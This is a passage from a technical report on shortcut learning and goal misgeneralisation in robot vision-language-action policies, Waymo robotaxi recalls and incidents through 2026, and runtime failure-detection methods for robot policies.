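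To establish the cause, the researchers built pairs of data sets in simulation. One set combined a range of camera angles with some object positions, and the other combined different angles with different positions. They tested each policy on the missing combinations. When each set covered a narrow range of angles and the two ranges were far apart, the policies followed the camera angle and never succeeded. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together reduced this reliance on camera angle and produced some successes in all three kinds of policy tested. More object positions also helped, except for a policy that received no instructions.

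In one experiment, researchers raised the number of camera angles from two to ten but gave each task its own angle. Success on new combinations fell to zero because the angle now identified the exact task.

Xing and colleagues also ran the two-bag experiment with a physical arm. They trained π0, the model that the phone-packing robots use, on 20 demonstrations from each camera, then tested each instruction with the camera it had not been paired with in training. People watched the videos and scored each trial 1 if the robot clearly did the task paired with that camera angle, 0.5 if its behaviour was mixed, and 0 if it attempted the task it was instructed to do.

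| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two bags, one camera each | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object recorded from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With computer-generated views from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object came with extra demonstrations, which might have helped by themselves. But the generated views also removed most of the shortcut without adding any demonstrations. Each condition had only ten trials, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the change in behaviour is large.

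Some working fleets have a similar structure. In the 16-robot fleet described earlier, separate robots brewed tea, made juice and packed shoes, so the scene in front of each robot was probably enough to identify its task. A shortcut based on the scene would do no harm while every robot kept its own job. It could cause mistakes if an operator put the tea set and the juicer on the same table, but nobody reports having tried this.

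### Altering one thing at a time

Most tests of vision-language-action models use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for one robot arm. The standard test repeats the training tasks with very small changes in object positions, so a policy can score well by repeating what it has learned. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models after changing one factor at a time. The table gives success rates for four of the models.

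| Model | Unchanged | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Instruction reworded | Lighting changed | Objects moved or added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 85.8% | 77.1% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% | 79.6% | 70.4% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 63.3% | 73.0% | 70.3% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 71.8% | 59.1% | 34.3% |

Rewording the instruction hurt performance less than moving the camera for nine of the ten models. To check whether the models understood the words, Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction. In one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded about as often as before. When they then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce in place of alphabet soup, success dropped almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task. If each training scene always came with the same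 request, the words added no information, just as at the two sites with one task each.

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a tin of soup, the robot grasped the soup. When they took the bottle away, it still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. Its movements hardly changed when they replaced the instruction with random letters. They report that success rates fell from over 90 per cent to zero under some changes, mainly to object positions and to the task itself. In one group of tasks with moved objects, π0 and OpenVLA always failed, but π0.5, a later version of π0, succeeded in 38 per cent of trials.

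Some of these changes are bigger than a robot would meet on an ordinary day. Fei and colleagues, for example, moved the camera by up to 75 degrees around the scene. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*, give a better idea of the effect of small disturbances. They altered eleven features of the robot's hardware, such as the camera mounting and the wear on the gripper pads, at five levels of severity. Average success across eight models fell from 93.2 per cent with unaltered hardware to 91.4 per cent at the mildest level, where a camera might be twisted by two degrees. It fell to 76.7 per cent at the middle level and 50.9 per cent at the highest.

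### Newer models and physical robots

The best models of 2026 do much better on these tests, but not on every kind of change. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a model that scores 87.8 per cent overall on the LIBERO-Plus changes, compared with 85.7 per cent for π0.5. The model succeeds in 96.2 per cent of trials when the arm starts in a new position, compared with less than 7 per cent for π0, but in only 60.9 per cent when the camera moves.

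Other recent models still fail when the camera or the robot changes. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) compared six open models and found average success of 58 per cent after camera changes and 60 per cent after changes to the robot. GR00T-N1.7's success rate fell to 38 per cent after changes to the robot. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), a policy failed every trial on five tasks when two objects were swapped, and further training by reinforcement learning did not help.

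Tests on physical robots are rarer. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes them as slow, costly and prone to evaluator bias, but more trustworthy than simulation. It addresses these problems with a program that uses earlier results to choose the most informative next trial.

*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) provides one of the few detailed sets of results from a physical robot. A robot arm that had learned from demonstrations picked a carrot off a moving conveyor in 24 of 25 trials under familiar conditions, but in only 8 of 25 under unfamiliar ones. When the carrot lay near the edge of the arm's working area, the arm did not reach far enough to grasp it firmly. The arm also moved a shuttlecock onto a plate in 21 of 30 familiar trials and 9 of 20 unfamiliar ones. After reinforcement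 learning, its successes under unfamiliar conditions rose to 17 of 25 with the carrot and 16 of 20 with the shuttlecock. The weakness therefore also exists outside simulation, although the size of the drop on these two tasks can't be compared with the LIBERO figures.

### Missing, discarded and unused information

Suppose a robot is told to fetch the blue cup but reaches for the green one. Its camera may not distinguish the two colours under the lighting. Alternatively, the camera may record the difference, but the network may lose it when converting the image into a representation. Or the representation may include the colour, but the part of the network that computes movements does not use it. The robot makes the same wrong reach in all three cases, but a better camera would help only in the first.

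Some hardware faults can't be detected from a single image, which is a form of state aliasing. Cui and colleagues tested one such fault by rotating the directions in which the arm carried out its commands, as happens when the calibration between camera and arm is wrong. The score of OpenVLA-OFT, which outputs small steps, fell from 96.6 to 67.3 per cent, while that of X-VLA, which outputs the position the gripper should reach, stayed at 96.8 per cent. X-VLA probably held up because each new command aims at the correct position again, so its errors don't accumulate. Changing how a policy issues commands can therefore make up for information missing from the sensor data.

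Loss inside the network is harder to establish. For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues compressed each image to 30 or 50 numbers, choosing sizes at which the reconstructions still looked good. Scores fell somewhat even when the misleading number was not on the screen. The compression may have removed details that mattered for play, but the researchers did not test this. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes a clearer case from a study of five models, in which averaging a network's internal values over all parts of its input destroyed information needed for action, even though the original values could be reconstructed well.

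To check what a network has kept, researchers use a *probe*, a small program trained to read one fact from the network's internal values, or activations. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) explains the usual procedure with π0.5. The researchers run recorded observations through the policy, save the activations z from one layer, and label each recording with the fact of interest, y. They then fit a linear function,

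ŷ = Wz + b,

and test it. In the cup example, y would be the colour of the cup in front of the robot. If the probe names the colour correctly in 99 per cent of new recordings, the network has kept it. A poor score is weaker evidence, because the colour may be there in a form that a linear function cannot read.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that probes recovered grounding, the link between an instruction and the things it refers to, with over 99 per cent accuracy. The researchers conclude that the fault lies in the later part of the network, which produces actions. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares designs and similarly attributes their difference in robustness to how the vision-language network's output reaches the policy, rather than to that network itself.

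A successful probe does not show that the policy uses the information the probe detects. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* acknowledges that researchers have to intervene to show this. They could replace the activations for "blue cup" with those for "green cup", without changing the image, and see whether the arm changes direction. If it doesn't, the policy is probably not using that information, at least in the layer they altered.

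Researchers can also change a model's inputs. Cui and colleagues tested models that receive a report of the arm's position as well as images. Adding noise to this report made no difference to average success. For OpenVLA-OFT, even a completely false report left success at 97 per cent in one group of tasks, so the policy evidently located the arm by sight. When the researchers gave 2 centimetres of noise to the program that drives the motors, success fell from 96 to 47 per cent, so errors of this size do matter. The test shows that the policy doesn't depend on the reported position, but it would take a probe to find out whether the network discards the report early or carries it along unused.

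### A wrong goal or a lost skill

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) distinguishes two ways a policy can fail in a new situation. In a *capability* failure, the policy acts incompetently, while in *goal misgeneralisation* it acts competently but towards a goal other than the intended one. "Goal" here means whatever the behaviour appears to achieve, and does not imply that the robot wants anything.

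Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the reward is correct, so it is a separate problem from a badly written reward, such as one given for closing empty boxes. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) explains that goal misgeneralisation requires training that is too uniform, or another goal that coincides with the intended one in training but not in use.

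Langosco and colleagues defined goal misgeneralization for reinforcement learning, but the distinction also applies to policies trained by imitation. A robot that neatly puts the tissue bag on the plate when told to move the snack bag has kept its skill but done the wrong task, while one that stops short of the carrot is attempting the right task and failing. Success rates alone do not distinguish these failures. The policy that always failed after two objects swapped places may have skilfully moved the wrong object or missed both, and we would need a description of its movements to know which.

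Xing and colleagues' scores distinguish attempts at the wrong task from failures of skill. Before training with the third object, the physical arm had a shortcut score of 0.6, and most of its failures came from doing the other task. After that training, its score was 0, so it attempted the right task in every trial, and the 25 per cent of trials that still failed did so for lack of skill.

Capability failures and wrong goals need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) discusses a policy that plans using a model of how the world responds to its actions. Improving that model should reduce capability failures, but if the policy is planning towards the wrong goal, a better model helps it reach that goal more reliably.

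### Wider data and larger models

These failures may come from narrow training, which larger models and more varied data might correct. There is good evidence that more varied data helps, but how much depends on what changes in the test. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional recordings with varied conditions. Its success rate rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent when the camera was moved, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent when the arm started in a new position, even though the same automated process produced the added data and the tests.

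The form of variety in the training data also matters. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a policy trained with one camera position succeeded in 16.8 per cent of trials with moved cameras. Training on mixed camera positions raised this to 74.7 per cent, but success with the original camera fell from 91.1 to 78.7 per cent. The best version trained on pairs of images showing the same moment from different angles, with a penalty for choosing different actions for the two. It succeeded in 87.2 per cent of trials with moved cameras and 94.2 per cent with the original one.

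Improvements from training on varied images don't seem to carry over to faults that don't show up in the images. OFT-Plus, one of the models Cui and colleagues tested, has the same design as OpenVLA-OFT but extra training on the LIBERO-Plus changes. It did better than OpenVLA-OFT when the researchers moved or turned the main camera, but almost exactly the same when they disturbed the calibration or the timing of commands. π0.5 had the highest average of all the models but the lowest score when the wrist camera was out of place.

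Training on random variations can also leave a wrong goal in place, because standard training maximises the average score. Suppose a robot must fetch a cup that stands at the left end of the shelf in 99 per cent of training scenes. A policy that always reaches to the left end loses only 1 per cent of the available reward, so training does little to correct it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes judging a policy by its largest shortfall from the best possible score in any scene. The left-reaching policy does badly on this measure because it fails completely when the cup is elsewhere. In simulated grid worlds, training methods based on this idea were more robust than ordinary random variation, though they did not always find the best policy by this measure.

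There is much less evidence about model size. π0.5 is far more robust than π0, but its training data changed too. Xing and colleagues point out that its developers kept the tasks fixed while varying other conditions when they collected data. Large pretrained models can still learn shortcuts, as π0 did from 40 demonstrations with two bags. None of these experiments changed only the size of the network, so they can't show how much size contributes.

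The results suggest that each site in a multi-site fleet should record some of the other sites' tasks. If each site only records more of its own tasks, the pool of data grows, but the camera angle still predicts the task.

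## Incidents in deployed robot fleets

Evidence about robot behaviour on public roads comes mostly from things that went wrong, rather than from laboratory experiments in which researchers move one camera or swap one object and watch what the robot does. Robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver, are the best-documented large robot fleets, partly because US vehicle makers must report safety defects to a federal regulator, which publishes the reports. Most of the cases here come from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company.

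### Why one fault can reach every car

Each Waymo car runs a program called the automated driving system. In such a program, the parts that recognise objects and predict how they will move are typically neural networks trained on recorded driving, and other parts are conventional code. Engineers train and test each new version centrally, and the company then sends it to the fleet. The cars do not train themselves on the road. This resembles the phone-packing robots' shared policy, except that only part of the cars' software is learned.

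A fault in a software release is present in every car that runs it, whereas a recall of brake parts may cover thousands of cars of which only a few contain a bad part. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), on its cars' behaviour near school buses, estimates that all 3,067 affected vehicles had the defect. The cars didn't need to go back to a workshop, because Waymo owns them all and can send them new software. It had finished doing so before it filed the report.

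Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank in the school-bus report and in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which concerns freeway construction zones. Elsewhere on the form, Waymo describes what the software failed to do, such as recognise a closure or predict another vehicle's behaviour, but does not identify the network or code involved. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the part that predicted wrongly was learned or programmed.

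Two federal agencies investigate such cases. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and can investigate defects and whether recalls are adequate. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates individual accidents and incidents, determines a probable cause and makes recommendations, but cannot order a recall.

### A towed pickup and a hidden officer

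On 11 December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix struck a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards. The pickup sat at an angle across a traffic lane and a turning lane. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car struck the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo said its software had mispredicted how the pickup would move because the two trucks faced different directions.

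Vehicles usually travel in the direction they point. A predictor that relied on this would have predicted that the pickup would leave the lane, when it was actually following the tow truck. Laboratory tests reveal shortcuts of this kind. Motion prediction is usually learned, so the error most likely came from a learned component, although Waymo did not say so.

The second collision didn't depend on the first. Both cars ran the same software and encountered the same unusual pickup, so the failure was common to the fleet rather than emergent. Two human drivers might also have misjudged the pickup, but one driver's mistake would be much weaker evidence of what the next would do. Waymo updated its cars between 20 December and 12 January.

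A more recent case involves a car's memory of an instruction. On 8 May 2026, police officers were directing traffic by hand at a junction, according to *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, TecnoAndroid's Italian account of the recall report. An officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped at the line. Crossing traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer. When the junction ahead looked clear, the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*.

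Waymo's analysis found that the software did not properly retain an officer's command while the officer was out of sight, the newspaper Tiền Phong reports in *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. The car had recognised and obeyed the signal, so the failure came later. With the officer hidden, the view resembles an ordinary clear junction. This is a case of state aliasing, and the software can tell the two situations apart only if it keeps a record of the earlier signal.

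It is unknown whether a learned component failed. Programmers may have written a rule that discarded the command when the officer went out of view, or a network with memory may have failed to retain it. The rule would cause the fault whenever an officer was hidden. A memory fault might depend on how long the car waited or what passed in front of it, and would be harder to find by testing a few junctions.

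Waymo told regulators that this was the only collision it had linked to the fault. It began sending updates in mid-September, about four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November. It filed the recall on 19 November for all 4,488 cars, apparently its whole driverless fleet.

### Closed freeway lanes

The first closed-lane incidents in Waymo's recall reports happened in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past closure signs at a freeway ramp and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. The company restricted freeway driving again, and in June it recalled 3,871 cars.

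Waymo attributed the Bay Area events to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. Failing to recognise the zone is a fault in perception, which is usually learned, whereas recognising it but treating another hazard as more urgent is a fault in how the software ranks dangers, which engineers may have programmed by hand. Waymo did not publish how many of the seven cars showed each fault.

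The remedy addressed both possibilities. New software improved recognition of construction zones, prioritised them more suitably over other hazards, and slowed cars that might already be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures beforehand and increase the help available from remote staff. It began updating cars on 16 June and resumed some freeway driving on 25 June. By 29 June, every car capable of driverless operation had the new software.

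The failures recurred in the autumn, when Waymo recorded eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles marked the closures, according to Tiền Phong. On 6 November, the company narrowed the conditions in which its cars could use freeways, to make such incidents less likely. Three days later, three more cars entered a construction zone marked with cones.

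The next day, another Waymo car met a rolling roadblock, in which a police car zigzags slowly across all the lanes with its lights on so that nobody can pass and the road ahead empties (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The Waymo car tried to pass and briefly drove on the shoulder before the police blocked it, according to Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Its movements would have suited a slow vehicle that it was free to overtake, so they fit the definition of confused behaviour. The cause is not public.

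California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Engadget, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*) and cited three cases of cars entering construction zones in Burlingame. On 18 November, Waymo suspended freeway service nationwide, and the next day it filed a second closed-lane recall, for 4,488 cars.

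The autumn incidents show that the June remedy did not solve the whole problem, but they don't show that it had no effect. A lane closed by patrol cars differs from the construction zones the remedy was designed for. The three incidents of 9 November are harder to explain, because they involved coned construction zones. Those cars may have been sixth-generation, since the June recall covered only the fifth generation, while the November recall covers both.

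The spring events also show how a shared fault distorts a count. All 13 fell on only three dates. If the software handled a road closure badly, car after car could drive into it until somebody at the company intervened. The 13 events may therefore be evidence about only three or four situations, fewer than if 13 separate drivers had each made a mistake in a different place.

Identical software responding to the same cones is enough to explain why seven Waymo cars passed through them. Nothing in Waymo's account suggests that each car was following the one ahead. Engineers could check this by replaying the seventh car's approach with the other six removed.

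A similar recall in May 2026 concerned flooded roads. An empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, slowed but drove into floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that on faster roads the company's cars "may slow but not stop" after detecting a lane that might be impassable. The software had therefore detected the water but responded too weakly. This resembles a robot whose network represents the colour of a cup but whose movements don't depend on it, although a hand-written rule could also produce this behaviour. As an interim measure, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps.

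### School buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop, and remain stopped, for a school bus displaying its stop signals. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October 2025, after media reports that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped bus. Officials in Austin reported 19 violations by Waymo cars during the school year that had just begun.

Waymo traced the behaviour to an interaction between a new software release and an older feature that stops cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The release of 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software could wrongly classify a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then moved off to clear the road and passed the bus while the bus's signals were still active.

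By this account, the older feature had caused no such trouble before the release, and the new predictions would have caused none in this situation without it. A test of either part alone could therefore have missed the problem. The change to prediction may well have involved a newly trained network, but Waymo described it only as a change of "method", so the role of learning is unknown.

Waymo's monitoring found the first known event on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. Engineers identified the cause in October. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo sent out an urgent update that stopped clearing the road from taking priority over staying stopped. According to Waymo, the update did not correct the faulty prediction, so a car might still wrongly predict that it was in the way, but it should no longer act on that prediction beside a school bus.

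The Austin school district counted five more violations in November and another on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. Some of the November cases may have involved cars that did not yet have the update, but the December case came two weeks after Waymo had updated the last car.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident on 12 January 2026 that had a different immediate cause. A bus in Austin was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

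In January, as in September, a car stopped for a bus and then set off too early. The software had misjudged the traffic in September, but in January a person had given it wrong information, so even a perfect fix for the first fault would not have prevented the second. The software may still have contributed in January, because the car needed a person to answer a question that it should have been able to resolve from its own cameras, and because its design let it drive on after a single mistaken reply. The NTSB's account is preliminary and does not determine a probable cause.

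On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked. It covers 2,895 cars, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA said it opened the query because most of the incidents identified in its first inquiry happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished the update.

This is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show that the update failed to reduce the number of violations. The faulty release had been in wide use for about two months before the update was complete, and nearly a year passed between then and the new inquiry. Even at a constant rate, most violations would have come after the update because that period was longer. School holidays and the growth of the fleet also complicate the comparison. The later incidents do show that at least one way of passing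 a bus illegally remained, and NHTSA has set out to find the causes and judge the remedy.

### When the cars affect one another

Each of the failures so far could happen to a car that was the only Waymo on the road. A few incidents needed several.

In August 2024, people living beside a San Francisco car park heard Waymo's empty cars honking at one another in the early hours. Waymo said it had recently programmed its cars to honk when another vehicle reversed too close to them, to prevent low-speed collisions. This happened occasionally on the street, but in the car park the cars manoeuvred around one another all night and repeatedly set off one another's horns by reversing. Waymo's first software patch changed the behaviour but did not end it.

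This was emergent behaviour in the sense used by Altmann and colleagues, since a single car in an empty car park would never have honked. It was also unexpected. Waymo admitted that it had not anticipated so much honking in its own car parks. But the honking was started by a programmed rule that each car followed correctly, so it does not imply a fault in any learned component.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases they first ask a remote worker to confirm. Waymo said afterwards that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests for confirmation came in a burst, replies slowed, and waiting cars blocked other traffic.

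A calculation with invented numbers shows how a power cut can quickly overwhelm the workers who answer cars' requests for confirmation. Suppose 1,000 cars each need a confirmation about every 50 minutes, and each reply takes a worker half a minute. The cars send about 20 requests a minute, enough to keep ten workers busy, so a team of 20 has twice the capacity it needs. If each car needs a confirmation after every ten minutes of driving during a power cut, the fleet would send 100 requests a minute, and the team can answer only 40.

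The queue grows until so many cars are waiting that new requests also fall to 40 a minute. If W is the average time in minutes between a request and its answer, each car sends one request every 10 + W minutes, so

1,000 / (10 + W) = 40,

which gives W = 15. At any moment, 40 × 15 = 600 of the 1,000 cars are standing still. With 50 workers, almost every reply would have come promptly. A developer who tested one car at a dark junction would have measured a delay of half a minute and seen nothing wrong.

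Waymo designed the cars to ask for confirmation and planned how many staff would be on duty. A learned component may have affected how often the cars asked, if requests depended on a perception network's confidence, but Waymo has not published this information. Nothing suggests that the cars misjudged the junctions.

Remote assistance can fail because the answer is wrong, as in Austin, or because it comes too late. Waymo could prevent overload by having cars request help less often, but the cars would then have to make more decisions without it. The company's June remedy for construction zones instead made more remote assistance available there, which helps only when somebody is free to respond.

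How closely the stoppage of robotaxis in the Chinese city of Wuhan resembles the San Francisco incident depends on its cause. If a central server or a network link fails, every car that relies on it can stop, even one that is alone on its street. That would be a fleet-wide failure, like a faulty release, and only the traffic jam behind the cars would require a group. If requests from the cars overwhelm a service that is working normally, the group itself causes the stoppage. An investigator could tell the two causes apart from a server's record of failed and delayed replies, but not from pictures of stationary cars.

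### Warehouses, pavements and homes

American recall law applies to motor vehicles and their equipment, so companies do not file reports like Waymo's for robots that work inside warehouses. Employers must report severe injuries at work, but not a robot that blocks an aisle for an hour without hurting anyone. Delivery robots on pavements and humanoids on trial in factories or homes also mostly fall outside the recall system. Their operators may keep equally detailed logs, but have less obligation to publish them.

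Research fleets partly fill the gap. The log of the 96 packing robots, which records 30 faults on 22 robots in one working day, is closer to a deployed fleet's record than most laboratory results are. However, it comes from a supervised trial in which every robot had its own work area, so it can't show how such robots would obstruct one another in a shared aisle.

Warehouse incidents would also need to be sorted by whether learned behaviour caused them. In many warehouses, a central program plans the robots' routes, so a jam may come from an error in conventional planning software. The simulated planning agents that blocked each other at a doorway likewise involved no learning.

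### The recalls and inquiries in December 2026

The table is current as of the start of December 2026, except where it shows an earlier date. The last row is about a car that struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January.

| Subject | Cars covered | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Closed freeway lanes, June recall | 3,871 | Software update completed 29 June, but incidents recurred in October |
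| Closed freeway lanes, November recall | 4,488 | No final remedy, and freeway service suspended |
| Officers' hand signals | 4,488 | Software update completed 6 November |
| School buses, recall of 2025 | 3,067 | Software update completed 17 November 2025 |
| School buses, NHTSA recall query | 2,895 | Open since 6 November |
| School buses, NTSB investigation | Austin incidents | Preliminary account published 3 March |
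| Flooded roads | 3,791 | Interim restrictions in place, with the final remedy still in development in May |
| Child struck in Santa Monica | One incident | NHTSA and NTSB inquiries opened |

The inquiry into the Santa Monica collision is still open and has not established fault. According to NHTSA, the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle and suffered minor injuries. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* reports Waymo's claims that its car braked from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder. The second claim depends on an estimate of what a person would have done, and it does not address whether a careful driver would have been travelling at 17 mph past double-parked cars near a school at drop-off time. Nothing published so far suggests that the car was confused.

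### Mileage and crash rates

A list of failures can make a fleet look dangerous even when it crashes less often than human drivers do. Alongside the recalls, Rivers quotes Waymo's claim that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

Insurance claims provide a partly independent check. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024) compared claims against Waymo over 25.3 million miles with data on human drivers from the insurer Swiss Re. Waymo's cars had nine claims for property damage and two for injury, which is 88 and 92 per cent fewer than the roughly 78 and 26 expected for human drivers. Swiss Re had its own data and a commercial reason to get the figures right, but some of the researchers worked for Waymo. The study also predates Waymo's public freeway service, so it offers little evidence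 about the conditions in which the closed-lane incidents occurred.

Deaths are so rare that a fleet must drive very far before anyone can measure its death rate. American roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven. If a fleet covers M miles without a death, a standard statistical rule gives 95 per cent confidence that its rate is below 3/M deaths per mile. The fleet would therefore need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate is below the American average.

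By the time a fleet has driven that many miles, it no longer runs the software that drove most of them. The school-bus fault came with one release and was present in most of the fleet for about two months. A fault like this would barely change an average over several years, even if it were serious while it lasted. A good long-term record is therefore only moderate evidence about the latest release.

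Crash rates also leave out most of the behaviour described here. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or from the 11 autumn incidents in closed lanes. California's regulator still considered the closed-lane incidents dangerous because people work in those lanes. An average crash rate can be accurate even when a regulator is right to be concerned about one recurring situation.

Human drivers often pass school buses illegally. In the January incident in Austin, five vehicles besides the Waymo car passed the bus. Waymo's safety board looked at human violation rates before it decided on the recall. A fair comparison would measure violations per encounter with a stopped bus, for robotaxis and human drivers on the same streets.

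### What the reports leave out

No one outside the company can calculate how often the cars enter closed lanes without knowing how many they encountered. The 11 known incidents in 40 days would mean a failure rate of about one in 90 if the cars encountered 1,000 closed lanes in that time, but about one in 9,000 if they encountered 100,000. Total mileage is not a substitute for this count, because most miles include no closed lane.

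The number of known incidents depends partly on whether anyone outside the company recorded them. The Austin school bus carried cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms, so a violation left evidence that the car's operator did not control. An incident in a closed freeway lane at night may leave no such evidence. Waymo found the first school-bus event through its own monitoring, and the car received no citation, so the public might never have learned of it without the later recall. Near-misses that break no obvious rule probably stay in company records.

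Incident counts that appear to cover the same thing can differ for legitimate reasons. Waymo linked 12 citations to the school-bus fault, while officials in Austin alone had documented 19 violations. Waymo counted citations it attributed to that fault, but the officials counted cars that passed a bus, regardless of the cause or whether anyone issued a citation.

Companies also choose what to include when they publish the cause of an incident. Waymo's school-bus update contained "other enhancements" to how its cars behave around buses, but the recall report does not describe them. If violations became rarer after the update, an outsider could not tell whether the stated repair or the other changes caused the drop.

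## Tests of methods that detect failures while robots operate

Before it passed the school bus in Austin, the Waymo car sent a question to a remote worker. Many learned policies cannot ask for help and output a movement for every observation, however unsuitable. A failure detector can be added to check them. At each step of an *episode* (one attempt at a task), it computes a score from the robot's observations, movements or internal values, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The choice of score determines which kinds of confused behaviour the detector can catch, and the threshold determines how many false alarms people have to deal with.

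### Unfamiliar observations

One possible score is the distance between the current observation and the training data. Raw images are a poor basis for measuring it, because a passing shadow changes thousands of pixels, so detectors usually work with the learned representation. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, compute

d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ),

where f lists the values in the last layer of the policy's network, μ gives their averages over the training data, and Σ describes how much they vary there, separately and together. For a single value, d is the number of standard deviations from the average. If the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, a value of 16 gives d² = 9. If the standard deviation is only 0.5, the same value gives 144. The score therefore reacts most strongly to changes in whatever hardly varied in training.

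Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, use a learned measure of unfamiliarity in their detector, FIPER. They train one network to reproduce the outputs of a second network, which has random, fixed weights, on observations from successful episodes. The score is the difference between the two networks' outputs, which is small for familiar observations and larger for unfamiliar ones.

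Seligmann and colleagues found that distance worked well when a robot endlessly retried a failed action or fell back on a default movement that did not fit the scene. Its main weakness is that unfamiliar but harmless situations also raise the score. In the real-robot tests reported in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), FIPER's observation score, used alone, raised an alarm in about 60 per cent of successful episodes.

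Distance also misses state aliasing, because two junctions that look identical are both familiar. And it can only reflect features the network has kept, so if the network has discarded the colour of a cup, distance can't show that the colour is new.

### Disagreement among actions

Many policies can produce several different actions for one observation, so a detector can sample a batch of them and measure how much they disagree. Variance is a misleading measure of this disagreement. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left, coded −1, or on the right, coded +1, and the sampled actions are split equally between the two. The variance is 1, although every action is safe. If the samples are spread evenly from −1 to +1, some of them lead straight into the obstacle, yet the variance is only about 0.33.

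Römer and colleagues use entropy, which measures how many distinct options the samples cover. They divide the range of movement into bins and compute −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of samples in each bin. With ten bins, the clean choice between left and right scores 1 bit and the even spread scores 3.3 bits, so entropy ranks the two cases correctly.

A detector can also compare successive plans. If a policy plans a block of movements and the robot carries out only the first part before the policy plans again, the old and new plans overlap. Seligmann and colleagues measure the gap between them and divide it by how far the gripper moves in that stretch, so a gap of one centimetre counts for more in a slow, precise movement. They then average the result over time, because a single change of plan is often sensible. This score worked best on robots that made rapid, jerky movements. It can't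 be used on a robot that carries out each whole block, because the plans never overlap.

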